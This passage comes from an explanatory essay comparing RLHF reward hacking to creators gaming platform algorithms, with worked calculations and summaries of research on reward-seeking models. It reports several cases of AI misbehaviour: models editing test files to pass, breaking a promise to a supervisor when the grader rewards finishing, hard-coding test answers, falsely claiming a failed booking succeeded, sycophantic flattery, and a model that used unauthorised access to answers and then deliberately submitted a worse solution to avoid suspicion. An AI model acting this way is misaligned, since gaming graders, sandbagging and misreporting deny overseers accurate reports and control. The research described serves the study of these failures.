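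The gold judge is itself a language model, so the gap between 28% and 72% may partly reflect a stricter judge. But strictness alone can't explain why one score fell as the other rose. Yang and colleagues also found that the model's responses became less varied and more like templates. Rubrics make this easy because generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear for many prompts, and a single habit can satisfy them all.

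### What makes gaming cheap for a model

The KL penalty for a feature depends on how rare the feature is under the reference model, not on how much work it would take a person. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference model's responses have some feature, and training makes the policy give only those responses, in the same relative proportions as before. The KL divergence is then $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.7 nats if half of the reference model's responses have the feature, 2.3 nats if a tenth do, and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand does.

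This can reverse what is easy and hard for creators. A person needs some skill to write a page of fluent legal prose, but a policy needs almost no change if the reference model writes that way by default. Accuracy also requires little change when the reference model usually gets the answer right. It requires much more on hard questions, where confident wrong answers may be much more common than correct ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An assistant that already apologises often would need to change very little to exploit this.

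In the worked example, if gaming varied twice as much across the reference model's responses, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, each unit of gaming would incur a quarter of the penalty. Training would then raise gaming four times as much as quality. True utility would peak at 0.04 nats instead of 4, with a gain of only 0.06.

A large enough advantage in score can outweigh an answer's rarity. Suppose that one in a thousand of the reference model's answers to a hard question is correct, half are wrong but confident, and the rest are wrong and hesitant, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 respectively.

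| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Correct | Wrong but confident | Wrong and hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 50% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 14% | 0.3% |

A stronger KL penalty can favour gaming if the reward model recognises correct answers but the reference model rarely produces them. In that case, training mainly makes the policy more confident under a strong penalty and more accurate under a weak one. If the reward model scored confident errors highest, a weaker penalty would make the gaming worse.

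Another obstacle in practice is that a training algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples. Yang and colleagues sampled responses to each prompt in groups of 16. If one answer in a thousand is correct, about 98% of such groups contain no correct answer, while nearly every group contains confident errors. Early in training, the policy would therefore become more confident even with the weaker penalty.

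The KL figures in training logs can make gaming seem to require even less change to the model than it does. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model that learned to sound like a lawyer. Over the full training run, its answers grew by 86 words on average and used more citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Early in the run, between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%, but the logged KL divergence was still only 0.007 nats.

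If the logged figure of 0.007 nats described whole responses, it would be too small to explain the fall in accuracy. Two distributions that far apart can differ by at most about 6 percentage points in the probability of any outcome. Allowing for the small movement before step 15, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points between the two checkpoints, but it fell by 17. Some of the difference may be chance, because there were few questions. The figure is also probably an average per token (a word or part of a word). A response of 300 tokens would then be about 2 nats from the reference model. That would still be a small divergence for the loss of a third of the correct answers, but it is within the range where the measured curves show large changes in quality.

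## What the producer knows about the score and whether it acts on it

Training taught a legal reasoning model to sound like a lawyer, but that alone doesn't show that the model knew what its evaluator rewarded. A content creator can know a lot about an evaluator. For example, anyone who had read X's released code could change their next post before seeing how the last one did. Whether a policy can do something similar depends on what information it receives about the score and whether it uses that information to plan.

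### What "gradient access" means

Because training uses gradients, a policy can seem to have a much better view of its evaluator than a creator does. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. In RLHF, the gradient that matters most is that of the policy's own probabilities. For a given prompt, if $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient of the average score is

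$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The last step uses $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ gives the change in the parameters that would make response $y$ more likely, and the training algorithm can calculate it from the policy alone. The algorithm uses the reward model only to get the number $r(y)$ and never differentiates the model. If unit tests or a person supplied the same number, the update would be the same.

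*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) shows how little this number can convey. In its simplified model of training, a policy takes several steps in each episode, and the update multiplies the sum of one term per step by a single reward. Under one of its rules, the reward is 1 if every step was correct and 0 otherwise. An episode with nine of ten steps correct therefore gets the same reward as one with none correct, and the update doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

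The training algorithm can calculate exactly how to adjust the model to make a response more likely, but its only guide to whether it should is a numerical score. A creator such as a comedian, by contrast, may have a good idea of why people laughed at a joke but can't calculate which changes to their own brain would produce more jokes like it.

Some methods for training image generators use a different gradient, that of the score with respect to the output. An image is a list of numbers that can change by small amounts, so the algorithm can differentiate the score with respect to each of them and carry the result back to the generator's parameters:

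$$\nabla_\theta\, r(y_\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial y_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, r(y_\theta)$$

A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers. One backward pass through the reward model shows how a small change to any of them would affect the score. Learning this from scores alone would take about 3.1 million queries. A creator with this kind of access could see how any small edit to a thumbnail would affect its score in the ranking system.

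This is hard to do with text because no response lies 1% of the way from "good" to "great". A reward model turns each token into a vector, and the score has a gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step along the gradient usually produces a vector that matches no token. Researchers can train on blends of tokens instead, but the reward model then scores inputs that nobody could write and no human rater has judged.

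The designer can still use the reward model's gradients to look for its flaws. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors for two tokens, replacing the first with the second changes the score by roughly

$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_a} r$$

A 300-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows about 30 million single-token replacements. The designer can roughly rank them all with one gradient calculation, then check the most promising few hundred by querying the reward model. If a meaningless phrase raises the score, the designer has found a flaw that the policy might otherwise have learned to exploit in training. Engineers at a platform can examine their own ranking network in the same way, but creators and policies normally cannot.

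### Posting and reading the numbers

Ordinary RLHF therefore resembles a creator who posts something, reads the numbers and posts again. One difference is that the model makes far more attempts. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, with four prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt. This produced 38,400 scores, which a creator who posted once a day would need about 105 years to get.

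Zhong's run was a toy project in which the model scored itself, and experiments with larger models can use many more scores. Selecting the best of 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts took Aouad and colleagues over a million scores. But an organisation can make up some of the difference. The Upworthy trials covered nearly three times as many headline variations as there were scores in Zhong's run.

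A creator's numbers are also much noisier than a reward model's scores. At Upworthy, one more negative word in a headline changed the click rate so little that the site would have to show each headline to about 1.1 million readers for the difference to equal two standard errors. The researchers could detect the effect only by combining thousands of trials. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring each headline once would reveal the difference. It also scores responses that no audience would ever have seen, while a creator learns very little from a post that reaches ten people.

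Creators can also watch a rival's successful video and work out why people liked it, whereas an ordinary policy update uses only the policy's own responses. But a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from its pretraining text, which may include articles about how developers train and grade language models. The update formula allows the policy to use this knowledge but doesn't require it to.

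### What selection can do without a strategist

Biologists describe selection with the Price equation. Leaving aside changes that arise in other ways, the average amount of a trait in a population changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

where $s$ is how much of the trait an individual has and $w$ is its number of offspring relative to the average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. Its first experiment used a simple policy that chose from a fixed set of actions for each prompt. Every action either had a certain trait or didn't. The reward depended on the action's quality, and the researchers varied how strongly the trait was correlated with quality. They kept the reward function the same throughout, but traits that were correlated with reward spread and traits that were negatively correlated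 with it became rarer.

For a language model, the trait might be using bulleted lists. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and lists appear in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. If training makes every answer correct without otherwise changing what correct answers look like, the share with lists rises from 50% to 60%. This happens even though nobody rewarded lists, and it doesn't require the policy to model whether the evaluator likes them.

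How common a trait becomes also depends on how common it was to begin with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a behaviour's initial frequency and its effect on the score to predict how common the behaviour will be after reinforcement learning. It also predicts that the score rises in proportion to the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. The developers fitted a single constant on one run and didn't need to know whether any of the models had a plan. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

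Under the formula for the optimal policy, how often a behaviour appears depends partly on how often the reference model already produces it. With a penalty weight of 0.25, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a behaviour's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. If 1% of the reference model's answers open with flattery, and flattery raises the score by one point, the optimal policy flatters in 36% of its answers. If only one in a million of the reference model's answers opens with flattery, the share rises to just 0.005%, and if none do, it stays at zero. A creator who had never flattered anyone, by contrast, could start tomorrow after reading that the algorithm rewards it.

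*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that selection acts only on what an agent does, whatever objectives it was built with. The paper proves that in a sandbox, where only task success counts, selection favours a policy that always takes the action that completes the task. Two models that respond identically for different reasons get identical scores, so it is impossible to tell from high scores alone whether a model is trying to get them.

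Selection can also produce very different policies from the same starting point. Zhong ran the self-scoring experiment 60 times with the same prompts in the same order. One model came to identify itself as the Guardian Angel of China, while another learned to announce that its answer was "a full Band 10/10". Small differences in early responses may have sent the runs in different directions. However, because each model scored itself, the evaluator also changed during training, so a fixed reward model might produce less variety.

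Selection may also explain some of the gaming by human creators. If sensational channels grow and sober ones close, the average video becomes more sensational even if no creator changes their style or understands the algorithm. The theorems about creators assume deliberate choice, but at least some of their predictions could come true without it.

### Whether a policy can come to want the score

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues against assuming that training creates an agent that wants reward. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of their environment, which include the usual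 algorithms for RLHF.

The update formula supports this argument. The score multiplies the update after the policy has responded and is never part of the policy's input. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a high-scoring response, and that computation could be about pizza, politeness or anything else that went with high scores. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to unit tests is exploiting its evaluator, but this may be a learned habit. If so, the model would do the same even when no score depended on the tests.

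*when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are algorithms that predict the reward from each possible action and then search for the best one. Best-of-$n$ selection similarly picks the response with the highest actual score, so the system as a whole optimizes for the score even if the model that writes the responses has never represented it.

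A stronger reply starts from Turner's description of the update. Language models can learn about graders from their training data, or infer from a task that something will check their work. If reasoning about what the grader rewards leads to higher scores, training will strengthen that reasoning, as it does any other computation that raises scores. Selection could then turn a policy without a strategy into one that has one.

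Variety in training may favour responses that rely on inferring what the grader rewards. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses in each environment use a trick that works only there, and one in a million infer what the grader rewards, which helps in every environment. Training provides enough updates to multiply the odds of a strategy that works in every environment by $e^{14}$. If training is divided equally among $K$ environments, each local trick gets $1/K$ of the updates, so its odds are multiplied by $e^{14/K}$. All other responses stay as they were.

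| Number of environments | Share using the local trick | Share working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 83% | 9% |
| 14 | 1% | 54% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. With one environment, the local trick wins because it was much more common at the start. With 14, each local trick gets too little training to spread, but thinking about the grader improves the score in every environment. The calculation assumes that both strategies are equally useful where they work and that what the model learns about graders in one environment transfers completely to the others.

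*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a more developed toy model. More diverse training again makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make up for reward-seeking thoughts being very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

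That prediction doesn't show that any particular model seeks reward. A framework for traits also needs a way to recognise them, and a motive is harder to recognise than a habit of writing lists. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that could do equally well in training, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise.

Others think the evidence is already strong. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, argued in lectures in November 2026 that current methods produce models that want high scores. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Training could also have this effect on a model that has no desire for a high score, because the penalty falls only on cheating that the evaluator detects. To tell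 the two explanations apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about the score without changing what it has been rewarded for.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with models from OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. Their method has four steps:

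1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might want single quotation marks around text and the users double ones.
2. Have a language model turn each side of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. These describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on it.
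3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their code.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses style $f$ when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, the difference between the copies is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive difference means that the model favors the style the grader supposedly prefers. The fine-tuning trains the model only to predict the documents' text, so no score rewards it for using either style. A habit that had merely been selected for would not be expected to change with the grader's supposed preferences.

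The researchers included a second authority because their first attempts, with only one, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. When two authorities disagree, this inference can't explain the result.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the researchers think this version learned its intended preference less thoroughly than the others did.

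They then studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other authority. Conflicts between the other authorities changed much less, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but smaller and more mixed on some of the longer tasks.

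One experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
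|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The late model's rate was already close to 87% before it read the documents, so they didn't make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

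The team also tested two models that had learned to pass unit tests by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short Python problems, the average shift in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 15 points for the version that cheated and 2 for the original. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general about pleasing graders.

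These are good reasons to think that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that acts on beliefs about its evaluator. But the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short and simple tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The graders were automated code graders, not reward models trained on human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might be most aware of what is rewarded in conversations, but they didn't test this.

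vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect didn't appear. Olmo may not have learned to seek reward, or it may not have recalled the documents when writing code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret for this reason.

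There is some evidence that other models attend to graders too. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was evidently using that representation to get higher scores.

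### Habits and plans in the same model

A model can be strategic in some situations and not in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on benchmarks. But it was no worse than the regular model when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or when someone encouraged it to escape onto the internet. It complied with such requests only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

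Astral Codex Ten also discusses a theory by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who separates reflexes from goal-seeking. A model that has picked up a clickbait style as a reflex may open a plain answer about share prices by teasing the third of three reasons, and it will keep doing this even after a user has repeatedly asked it to stop. Breaking into a system to find the answers to a test is goal-seeking, because it takes many steps that each make sense only as a way of reaching the goal. On this theory, reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, but goal-seeking misbehaviour mostly doesn't.

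If this is right, the analogy is weakest where a model's gaming looks most like a creator's. A YouTuber who writes a clickbait title usually expects it to attract viewers and will drop it if the algorithm starts penalizing it. A chatbot that writes in the same style may have no expectations at all. Developers can still remove the habit by changing the scores and training the model further, but telling the model that the scores have changed might not be enough.

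John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a slightly different division, between tasks with automated checks and tasks that a grader marks against a looser rubric. A model can hack an automated check, but it can only flatter or impress a grader. Reward models trained on human comparisons are more like such a grader, so gaming in RLHF may be subtle even if the policy is strategic.

Cheating rates alone don't show whether a model cares about the score. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, in a benchmark by the startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A low rate could mean that a model doesn't care about the score or that it recognised the scenario as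 a test of honesty. Højmark and colleagues saw the second possibility in their own tests, where one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

### Which results about creators need foresight

The results about creators differ in how much planning they require. For some of them, it's enough that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

| Result about creators | Is selection enough? |
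|---|---|
| Producers game the score when gaming pays | Yes, if the policy sometimes samples the gaming |
| Content with more gaming has more quality | Yes, if users can refuse content |
| Rivals settle on a randomised equilibrium | Sometimes |
| Publishing the scoring rule changes what producers make | No |
| Producers accept lower scores now to influence the evaluator later | No |

The first result requires only the formula for the optimal policy, which contains scores and reference probabilities but no beliefs. Wang and Huang's distortion index also contains no beliefs and depends on how the evaluation weighs each dimension of quality. For the second result, if refused content scored zero, a creator could arrive by trial and error at the same mix of quality and gaming that it would choose by calculation.

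Selection can lead competing producers to an equilibrium, but this is less certain when the equilibrium is randomised. In matching pennies, a player who understands the game can play the equilibrium by flipping a coin, but two populations that each shift towards whichever side is currently doing better can keep circling the even mixture without settling on it.

Strategic classification falls between these cases. The parents who needed 150 books could read the school's rule and buy exactly enough. A policy trained by trial and error would get no signal from 120 books or 149, since both lead to rejection. It would have to reach 150 by chance. A reward model's score usually rises gradually, which makes the search much easier.

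Immorlica and colleagues' argument for publishing the scoring rule depends on producers being able to read it and act on it. Publication doesn't affect a policy shaped only by selection, because the updates depend on the scores and not on any description of them. But the o3 checkpoints changed how they wrote code after training on documents about the grader, before anyone had scored their code. If a developer published its grading rubric and the text ended up in a later model's training data, that model could adapt to the rubric before its first score.

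Giving up some score today to influence tomorrow's evaluator takes even more foresight, and the standard RLHF objective discourages it because it scores each response separately. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the optimal policy cuts the odds of a response by 98% for each point of score the response gives up, regardless of what that sacrifice might achieve after the developer next retrains the reward model. Creators who care about next year's audience can make such a sacrifice because they will still be there to benefit.

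Longer tasks can reward planning, since the score may arrive only after hundreds of steps, and a model that learns to plan within a task could also plan beyond it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up accuracy because of what it expected an evaluator to think, which is closer to a creator's reasoning than anything in the update formula is.

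## Users who can leave and users who differ

Trial and error can teach a producer to pair gaming with quality, but only if users refuse content that has too much gaming. Platform users can do that, but a reward model scores every response, however bad. This casts doubt on whether two of the more surprising results about creators apply to RLHF: that quality and gaming rise together, and that quality rises when gaming becomes easier.

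### Why creators bother with quality

In the game that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, creators improve quality only because doing so lets them add more gaming before users refuse the content.

Suppose instead that users consume whatever the platform recommends, and keep the rest of the earlier example, with two creators, a baseline utility of 1 and a tolerance of 1. Creators then minimize the cost of reaching any level of engagement by gaming alone. If a unit of gaming costs $\gamma$, each creator picks an amount uniformly between 0 and $1/\gamma$, so an item with $g$ units of gaming wins with probability $\gamma g$, which equals its cost. The winning item has no quality and an average of $2/(3\gamma)$ units of gaming.

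| Cost of a unit of gaming | Quality if users can refuse | Utility if users can refuse | Quality if they can't | Utility if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0 | −5.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.083 | 0 | −0.33 |

If users can't refuse, both results disappear, because no creator makes anything of quality, however much gaming costs. The practical advice also changes. Making gaming five times as expensive lowers quality by almost three-quarters and barely helps users when they can refuse, but when they can't, it removes most of the harm without lowering quality.

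A policy under a KL penalty doesn't drop quality in this way, because each further unit of either feature adds more to the penalty than the last. But the objective doesn't reward putting quality and gaming in the same response.

### What could take the place of refusal

One candidate is a filter that removes responses below a minimum standard. This example uses the earlier policy, whose quality $q$ and gaming $g$ vary independently under the reference model, with a score of $q + g$ and a penalty weight of 1. True utility is $q - g + 1$, as for the creators, and the filter prevents the policy from giving any response with negative utility. The same increase in gaming incurs a smaller penalty when gaming varies more under the reference model, so the table compares standard deviations of 1 and 2 for gaming.

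| Filter | Spread of gaming | Average quality | Average gaming | Average utility | Correlation of quality and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Removes negative utility | 1 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Removes negative utility | 2 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 0.56 |

The filter restores both results. A heavily gamed response passes only if its quality is also high, so gaming and quality become correlated, and making gaming easier raises average quality from 1.29 to 1.64. As with the creators, users are still worse off when gaming is easy.

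This filter measures true utility perfectly, but a developer who had such a measure could use it as the reward. Real filters are usually other models, which have their own flaws.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested several such filters while training a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When GPT-4o mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told one user who was worried about subtitles at a film festival that they could be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. The filter often reduced harm in other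 settings, but none of the four versions was clearly the best.

Most of these filters were also weaker than a user's refusal. When users refuse a creator's content, the creator earns nothing for the resources spent making it, but a conversation that a developer discards has no effect on the policy. One version used the rejected conversations as negative examples, which is closer to refusal.

Another candidate is a rater who can reject both answers. The Bradley-Terry model could treat "neither" as a third option with a score fixed at zero:

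$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If both responses score −2, the rater rejects both 79% of the time, and if both score 2, only 6% of the time. The option to reject both would give the reward scale the zero point it otherwise lacks. But the standard objective doesn't use a zero point, so gaming that raises a score from −3 to −2 still benefits the policy as much as gaming that raises it from 2 to 3. To get the effect of refusal, the developer would have to add a rule that fails every response scoring below zero. That rule would again be a filter, this time with raters setting the standard.

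Users of a deployed model can also cancel, but they do so after training, and they leave the whole product. The threat of leaving sets a minimum quality for every item in the creators' game, and at most a minimum average quality for a model's answers, because someone who gets good answers most of the time won't cancel over one flattering reply.

People also keep using things that they would rather use less. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user with a deliberate side, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive side, which decides for how long. The algorithm maximises time spent and chooses between a tempting item and a more rewarding one. A user can steer it by refusing the tempting item, but gives up whatever enjoyment that item would have brought. If other users pull the algorithm strongly enough towards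 the tempting item, refusing is worthwhile only for a user whose horizon, roughly the number of interactions they plan for, is longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the reward from the better item and $r_a$ the reward from the tempting one. If these are 10 and 5, the user has to plan for more than two interactions. If they are 10 and 9, it takes more than ten. A user who thinks only about the current response has a horizon of one, which is never enough if the tempting item is worth anything at all.

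Shirali also shows that steering becomes easier if users can send a signal that slightly lowers their own reward. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 9, the tempting item holds people's attention twice as long, and clicking a button to show disinterest lowers the user's reward by 0.5. The required horizon then falls from ten interactions to six. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer could work similarly, provided that the user recognises what is wrong with the answer. But a user might well give a thumbs-up to one of Shirali's examples, a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating the user's feelings while delaying progress.

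### Three gaps between the score and the benefit

In RLHF, the score can differ from the user's benefit for three reasons, each of which has a counterpart on platforms.

| Gap | In RLHF | On a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The reward model's score differs from the rater's judgement | The predicted click differs from the actual click |
| Judgement | The rater's judgement differs from what benefits the rater | The click differs from enjoyment |
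| Averaging | The average rater differs from a particular user | Average enjoyment differs from one viewer's enjoyment |

More comparisons can narrow the prediction gap, but not the judgement gap if the raters keep making the same mistakes. Raters would need more time, better tools or more expertise to narrow that gap. Letting people refuse doesn't close it either, because they refuse only what seems bad to them. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could use predicted clicks to estimate which items a user would accept. This would work for a headline that readers find offensive, but not for one that misleads them into clicking.

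Platforms mostly avoid the averaging gap because they make a separate prediction for every user. An ordinary reward model scores a response without knowing who will read it. If 60% of raters prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 40% prefer gentle feedback, the reward model will score the blunt version 0.41 points higher. With a penalty weight of 0.25, a policy that initially gave each version half the time will give every user the blunt one 84% of the time.

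### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the first two gaps together. They compared models before and after RLHF on the training reward, the judgement of a person with limited time, and whether the answer was correct.

The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

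For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students surprisingly well, as they typically wrote two or three simple tests themselves. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgements, compared with 0.63 between one student and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their judgements. So the prediction gap was small here, and most of the problem was in the students' judgement.

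| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

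These results became well known, but researchers who later tried to build on them found problems in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that neither reward model for the question task received the passage. The policy received only the beginning of it, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

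Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference.

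Wen and colleagues reply that they left out the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. But their human evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it. Leaving it out therefore widened the prediction gap as well as imitating the judgement gap.

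The critics re-ran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown how people would judge the corrected model's wrong answers. The programming result seems more robust. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiments suggest that RLHF teaches models to persuade when the evaluator can't check the truth, and that this effect can shrink a lot when the evaluator can check it.

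### The GPT-4o update

A well-known case from a real product came soon afterwards. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

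Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal's influence. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, adds that the usual benchmarks looked good and that users preferred the new model in A/B tests, where different people get different versions. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

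The A/B tests matter most here because real users liked the update more. If the reward model had merely mispredicted what users liked, they should have liked it less, so at least part of the problem was the judgement gap. The result also counts against relying on users to leave, since the people who could compare the two versions by using them chose the worse one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if users come to regret flattery, but the company would have to wait to find out whether they do.

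### Models that single out users

Flattery is easy to detect when a model flatters everyone. Williams and colleagues studied whether a model could instead learn to show its worst behaviour only to the users who reward it.

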